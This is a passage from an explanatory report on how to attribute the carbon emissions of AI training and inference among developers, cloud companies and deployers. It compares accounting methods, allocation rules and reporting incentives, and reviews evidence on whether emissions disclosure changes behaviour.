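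Something similar can happen with electricity. Moving the running example's training run from the 400-gram grid to the 50-gram one saves 8,750 tonnes in an attributional account. But suppose both grids already use all the clean power they can generate. The extra 25 GWh would then come from a gas plant emitting 500 grams per kilowatt-hour on the 50-gram grid, or from older plants emitting 600 on the 400-gram grid (both invented figures). The move would cut emissions from 15,000 tonnes to 12,500, a saving of 2,500. Over a longer period the saving could change again, because steady demand may lead to new wind farms or new gas plants.

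The two methods also give different results for the bank. An attributional account assigns it 3,000 tonnes for training and about 9,000 for running the model. If the bank had never signed, most of the 9,000 might have been avoided, but all of the original training emissions would still have occurred.

Gillenwater warns against combining the two methods in one figure. Brander's example is British government guidance that once gave recycled waste a negative emission factor because recycling avoided landfill emissions. The resulting company totals neither added up to actual emissions nor showed how any decision had changed them. A dataset with a footprint of minus 600 tonnes has the same defect.

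The opposite mistake is to treat an attributional figure as a forecast. *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits Misleads Policymakers* (Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig, 2013) objects that analysts often present such results as if a policy based on them would deliver the calculated benefits. If a government told its agencies to buy the model with the lowest footprint per token, emissions would not necessarily fall by the difference between the footprints.

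### Whether to ignore past training

Once the developer has trained the base model, no customer can undo the 10,000 tonnes. *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* (Bashir, Gohil and colleagues, 2024) makes the equivalent argument about servers. It compares two Intel servers, released in 2019 and 2023, in a hypothetical small Swedish data centre. Making the newer one causes more emissions, but it uses about a third less energy for the same work. The table gives emissions for a fixed amount of computing over a year.

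| | Older server (grams) | Newer server (grams) |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Running it | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Total for the server that does the work | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Total for the data centre, which owns both | 1.39 | 1.12 |

The SCI formula favours the older server because it adds the emissions from making a server to those from running it. But the data centre has already bought both servers, so the 0.56 grams from making them count towards its total whichever one it uses. Choosing the older server raises that total by 24%.

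The researchers repeated the exercise with the inventory of an MIT data centre, which had 740 servers with an average age of 9.5 years. Scheduling by the combined figure raised total emissions by up to nearly 30%. With one way of spreading the manufacturing emissions, the increase was above 5% whenever the data centre was between 27% and 78% full. The increase disappears when the data centre is empty or full, because the scheduler then has no choice. The percentages are rough, because the estimates cover only processors and each job was placed once instead of replaying a year of arrivals, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. The researchers still recommend counting manufacturing emissions when a data centre decides which servers to buy.

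The same reasoning applies to a customer choosing between two existing models. Suppose the older model carries 100 grams per million tokens from training and 300 from operation, and the newer one carries 300 and 200. Using the newer model for the bank's 30 trillion tokens would avoid 3,000 tonnes of emissions, even though its total is higher (500 grams against 400), because the training emissions of both models have already occurred.

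If every customer counts only emissions from operation, though, developers have no reason to train fewer models. Suppose a developer releases a successor every year, and each one emits 10,000 tonnes in training and saves 20 grams per million tokens compared with its predecessor. If each model processes 100 trillion tokens before it is replaced, customers see a saving of 2,000 tonnes at every switch, but total emissions rise by 8,000 tonnes per model. Each successor would have to process 500 trillion tokens to save as much as its training emitted.

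A post on the SIGARCH blog makes a related argument about hardware, in reply to the computer scientist Andrew Chien, who had called embodied carbon a poor measure for chip designers. The post argues that counting embodied carbon reduces demand for carbon-intensive products and shows suppliers that buyers want lower emissions. It also suggests that manufacturing emissions grew so large partly because they were neglected, as designers improved energy efficiency at the expense of manufacturing. Training emissions could grow in a similar way if customers looked only at operation.

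The two arguments are compatible because they concern decisions made at different times. Before training, the developer can still avoid the emissions and should count all of them. A deployer choosing which existing model should answer a request should count only operation. A deployer signing a long contract falls between these cases because its payments help fund the developer's next model. The original 10,000 tonnes matter less to that decision than the amount of future training. Llopis-Garcia's ratio of development energy to serving energy is a more useful measure for this deployer, although it doesn't show how much development energy one more customer adds.

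### Charging two firms for the same tonne

An attribution rule can also weaken incentives by dividing each tonne of emissions among everyone who could have avoided it. Suppose the cloud company and the developer both influence a training run's emissions, and each tonne does $100 of damage. Each firm can cut x tonnes at a cost of 5x² dollars, so the next small cut costs about 10x dollars per tonne. Cutting is worthwhile until that cost reaches $100 per tonne, at 10 tonnes for each firm.

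If two firms split a carbon charge of $100 per tonne evenly, each saves only $50 for every tonne it avoids and stops cutting at 5 tonnes. If each firm pays the full $100, each cuts 10 tonnes, which is the efficient amount. The table compares these rules with charging only one of the firms. The net gain is the damage avoided minus the cost of the cuts. In the right-hand column, the cloud company's cuts cost ten times as much, 50x² dollars for x tonnes.

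| Who pays the $100 per tonne | Both firms can cut equally cheaply | Cloud company's cuts cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 10 tonnes, $750 gain | 5.5 tonnes, $413 gain |
| Developer pays all | 10 tonnes, $500 gain | 10 tonnes, $500 gain |
| Cloud company pays all | 10 tonnes, $500 gain | 1 tonne, $50 gain |
| Both pay in full | 20 tonnes, $1,000 gain | 11 tonnes, $550 gain |

Charging both firms in full gives the best result in either case. When one firm has most of the cheap options, charging it alone does nearly as well. Splitting the charge works less well as more firms join the chain. With four firms equally able to make cuts, each would pay $25 per tonne and cut 2.5 tonnes. Together they would still cut 10 tonnes, although the efficient amount would now be 40.

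The drawback of charging both firms in full is that together they pay twice for each tonne. If the run would have emitted 100 tonnes and the firms cut 20, they pay $16,000 in total for the remaining 80 tonnes, which do $8,000 of damage. If the run is worth $12,000 to them, they would cancel it even though its value exceeds the damage. A regulator could avoid this by refunding each firm a fixed $4,000, set in advance so that the refund doesn't depend on the firm's emissions.

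Felipe Caro and colleagues made the general argument in a 2013 paper on double counting in supply chains. In their model, several firms influence the same emissions, and charging them the true cost of carbon produces the best effort only if the shares of emissions assigned to each firm add up to more than the total.

This supports the GHG Protocol's decision to let Scope 3 accounts overlap, but only where a reported tonne costs the company something. The SIGARCH post gives one example, Microsoft's internal carbon tax, which the company bases on its own emissions accounts. Without a price or a binding target, overlap may have the opposite effect. Gillenwater argues that the less exclusively a rule assigns emissions, the more it dilutes accountability. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* adds that, since chains of influence have no natural end, a company could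 report almost any emission in the world. If the developer, the cloud company and three deployers all list the same tonne and none of them pays for it, each can wait for the others to act.

### Rules that count each tonne once

Overlapping shares can't add up to a correct total, so several researchers have looked for the best incentives available from shares that do.

Sanjith Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, in *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains*, consider a regulator or large buyer that doesn't know what it costs each firm to cut emissions. They find that, among the rules that count each tonne once, the Shapley value minimises the largest possible gap between actual pollution and the ideal level. In the right-hand column of the table above, the ideal cut is 11 tonnes. Charging the developer alone achieves 10, but a regulator that picked the wrong firm would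 get only 1. The Shapley value here is an even split, which achieves 5.5 whichever firm has the cheap options. A regulator that knows who controls the emissions can do better.

Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson (2018), in *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains*, apply the Shapley value to longer chains. An analyst first marks which firms are responsible for each process, and those firms share its emissions equally. A firm's share doesn't change when a process it isn't marked for becomes dirtier, so a bank's waste doesn't add to the developer's share. But a firm's incentive to cut emissions depends on how many firms are marked. If the analyst marks only the cloud company and the developer for the training run, each is assigned 5,000 tonnes. Marking the three deployers as well reduces each share to 2,000 tonnes, and the developer's share then falls by only a fifth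 of a tonne, instead of half a tonne, for each tonne it cuts.

Shared responsibility divides emissions between sellers and buyers at each step of the supply chain. The Integrated Sustainability Analysis group (ISA) at the University of Sydney developed the idea after producers began calculating their own ecological footprints. ISA's *Shared Producer and Consumer Responsibility* explains that consumers' footprints already covered the whole supply chain, so adding producers' footprints gave more than the national total. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues set out the theory in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* (2007). In the version ISA (2024) describes, each organisation keeps half of its own emissions and half of those it inherits from suppliers, and passes the rest to customers in proportion to what they buy.

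In the running example, this divides the 10,000 tonnes of training emissions as follows.

| Party | Inherits or emits (tonnes) | Keeps (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cloud company | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Developer | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Software firm, bank and hospital group together | 1,250 | 625 |
| Their users | 625 | 625 |

The shares add up to 10,000 tonnes, but the developer is assigned only an eighth. At $100 a tonne, it would save $12.50 for each tonne it avoided, even though it decides how large the model is. The shares also depend on company structure. If the developer merged with the cloud company, their combined share would fall from 3,750 tonnes to 2,500 with the same training run. Ciardiello and colleagues credit Lenzen and colleagues with early work on how stable such shares are when companies split.

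Robert Kaplan and Karthik Ramanna propose accounting for emissions the way companies account for inventory costs. Under their E-liability system, a company measures its direct emissions, adds those that came with its purchases, and assigns the total to its products. The buyer of each product takes over its emissions. According to a presentation from Kellogg College, Oxford (2023), the advantages are that each company needs data only from its immediate suppliers and that auditors check each emission once, where it occurs. Kaplan and Ramanna (2021) argue that the system would strengthen the incentive to cut emissions and make the figures harder to manipulate than those under the GHG Protocol.

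With a carbon price, E-liability could produce the efficient cut in the two-firm example without charging twice. If the final buyer pays $100 for every tonne it takes over, it should be willing to pay $100 more for a product that carries one tonne less. If that premium passes back along the chain, the developer and the cloud company each gain the full $100 for each tonne they cut, and the chain pays for each remaining tonne once. The premium passes back only if buyers can see reliable emissions figures and sellers can charge more for cleaner products. Where they can't, counting the tonne in full for both firms is the next best option. If nobody pays for the emissions, every firm can pass its balance on at no cost to itself.

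For AI, the system would still need a forecast of a model's lifetime use to assign training emissions to tokens. A free open-weight model has no sales to attach those emissions to. In that case, it seems best to leave the remaining emissions with the developer, since the developer decided to train the model.

### What the common rules reward

Most AI buyers today encounter simpler rules than these. The table shows what each rule encourages the parties to do if they benefit from lower reported emissions.

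| Rule | Developers | Cloud companies | Deployers | Data suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer reports training | Train less, reuse existing models | Offer cleaner power to win developers | Nothing about training | Offer ready-made data that saves developers work |
| Average training emissions per token | Train less, or sell more tokens | Run training more cleanly | Choose models with low averages | Very little |
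| Spending times a sector average | Cut prices | Cut prices | Negotiate discounts | Charge less |
| Market-based electricity | Rent from a company with clean-power contracts | Buy contracts | Choose providers with contracts | Very little |

If only the developer reports the training footprint, all of it is assigned to the party that chooses the model's size and the number of experiments. The rule also rewards reusing a base model over training from scratch, because a company that adapts one reports only the emissions from the adaptation, which were 500 tonnes for the medical software company in the earlier example. However, the developer can't choose the cloud company's power plants or cooling, so the rule works better if the cloud company also reports the same electricity in full, as it does under Scope 2. The emissions are then double counted, but only by the two firms that can cut them.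 A developer could still avoid the rule by having an affiliate train the model and then buying the finished product, so a sensible version would apply to whoever commissions the training.

A model's average footprint per token falls as people use it more. If the running example's model processes 200 trillion tokens instead of 100 trillion, its total per million tokens falls from 0.40 kg to 0.35 kg, while its emissions rise from 40,000 tonnes to 70,000. A developer with a target per million tokens could therefore meet it by giving away free accounts or switching on long answers by default. Some of the extra use may replace other models' work, but the average falls whether or not it does. A target in total tonnes, or a limit on the emissions from a typical finished task, would be harder to meet by increasing use.

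An average can also push customers towards unnecessary training. The hospital group is assigned 2,000 tonnes of training emissions for its 20 trillion tokens. Suppose it could train its own small model for 1,500 tonnes and run it with the same emissions as the current one. Switching would cut its reported emissions by 500 tonnes but raise actual emissions by 1,500, because the base model has already been trained.

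Spending-based estimates reward the wrong behaviour most directly. FinCo could lower its estimate of 13.4 tonnes by negotiating a discount, but paying 20% more for a provider with cleaner electricity would raise it to 16.1. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* notes that spending can also understate emissions, for instance when a provider subsidises its prices. A developer's estimate also rises if it pays to license a newspaper's archive instead of copying it.

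Market-based figures don't show wasted electricity once they reach zero. Suppose a competitor uses 50 GWh instead of 25 to train an equally good model. If both companies hold certificates for all their electricity, both report zero tonnes. At an invented price of $2 per megawatt-hour, certificates for the extra 25 GWh would cost $50,000 and remove 10,000 tonnes from the competitor's reported emissions, or $5 a tonne. The competitor would still have some reason to be efficient, because the extra electricity would cost $1.5 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, but its emissions figure would not add to that reason.

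Location-based emissions figures reward saving electricity and choosing a cleaner region, but not signing a contract that gets a new wind farm built. No single emissions figure rewards all three. The white paper recommends that providers publish their electricity use next to both location-based and market-based emissions, which at least lets customers see where an improvement came from. Deployers can already choose smaller models and cleaner regions, before anyone agrees on how to divide up the footprint of training. Carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between US grid regions.

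These rules mostly leave out data suppliers, which is acceptable when the emissions are small. A more important gap is that none of the rules clearly makes a crawler's operator responsible for the electricity websites use to respond to it, so the operator's accounts give it no reason to crawl less or use an existing copy of the web. The cut-off rule does reward reusing a dataset, but it gives the dataset's builder no credit for publishing it.

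### Whether reporting changes behaviour

These incentives work only if companies respond to the figures. The Ninth Circuit relied on studies linking mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting to emissions cuts of 7% to 8%, and at least three well-known studies found effects of about that size.

Downar and colleagues (2021) studied a British rule that has required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. They compared emissions from those companies' plants with emissions from plants owned by other European firms. The plants were already in the EU's emissions trading system, so verified figures existed for both groups before and after the rule. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross profit margins. But the trading system capped total emissions, so other companies may have used some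 of the permits that the British firms no longer needed.

The other two studies used the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which began collecting emissions data from large industrial facilities in 2010 and publishes it. Tomar (2023) found that facilities cut emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. Measurement alone didn't seem to have this effect. The evidence suggested that managers cut emissions after comparing their plants with their competitors' plants. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, and found that emission rates fell by 7% at the reporting plants. But owners with both kinds of plant shifted some emissions to the exempt ones.

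These findings apply only partly to AI. All three studies measured plants' direct emissions, whereas most of a cloud company's emissions come from electricity it buys. A cloud company can lower its market-based figure by buying certificates, which wouldn't lower a power plant's direct emissions. Tomar's result also depends on managers being able to compare similar facilities, which they can't do with a company-wide total that doesn't list AI separately. The shifting that Yang and colleagues found could also happen under California's law, where a developer can remove training from its mandatory report by renting servers instead of owning them.

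Much less evidence exists on Scope 3, because few companies have had to report it by law for long enough to study. The possible gains are large, since Gopalakrishnan and colleagues estimate that the supply chains of the 2,500 largest corporations produce more than 20% of global emissions. Reported figures are a poor way to look for an effect, because FinCo could cut its reported emissions by 76% just by replacing its spending-based estimate with its provider's lowest figure. A convincing study would have to measure electricity use directly.

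Nobody appears to have published a test of whether buyers choose different AI models when they see an energy label. Public rankings such as AI Energy Score don't track what their readers go on to buy. Buyers have little financial reason to respond to a label. At $100 a tonne, FinCo's 5.4 tonnes would cost $540, about 0.5% of what it spends on the model, so a small difference in price or quality would outweigh the carbon cost. A label would have to work through company climate targets or staff who care about energy use. It might do more by influencing the few people who set a company's default model than by relying on every employee to read it.

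Christina Bremer, Jan van der Scheer and Loïc Lannelongue presented the design of a trial across several research organisations in *LOCO 2026 Lightning Talk Abstracts* (2026), the programme of a September workshop on low-carbon computing. The trial is meant to test whether measuring the carbon footprint of scientific computing changes what people do. Scientists who run their own jobs can see and control more than a bank's chatbot users can, so an effect among them would not guarantee one among AI customers.
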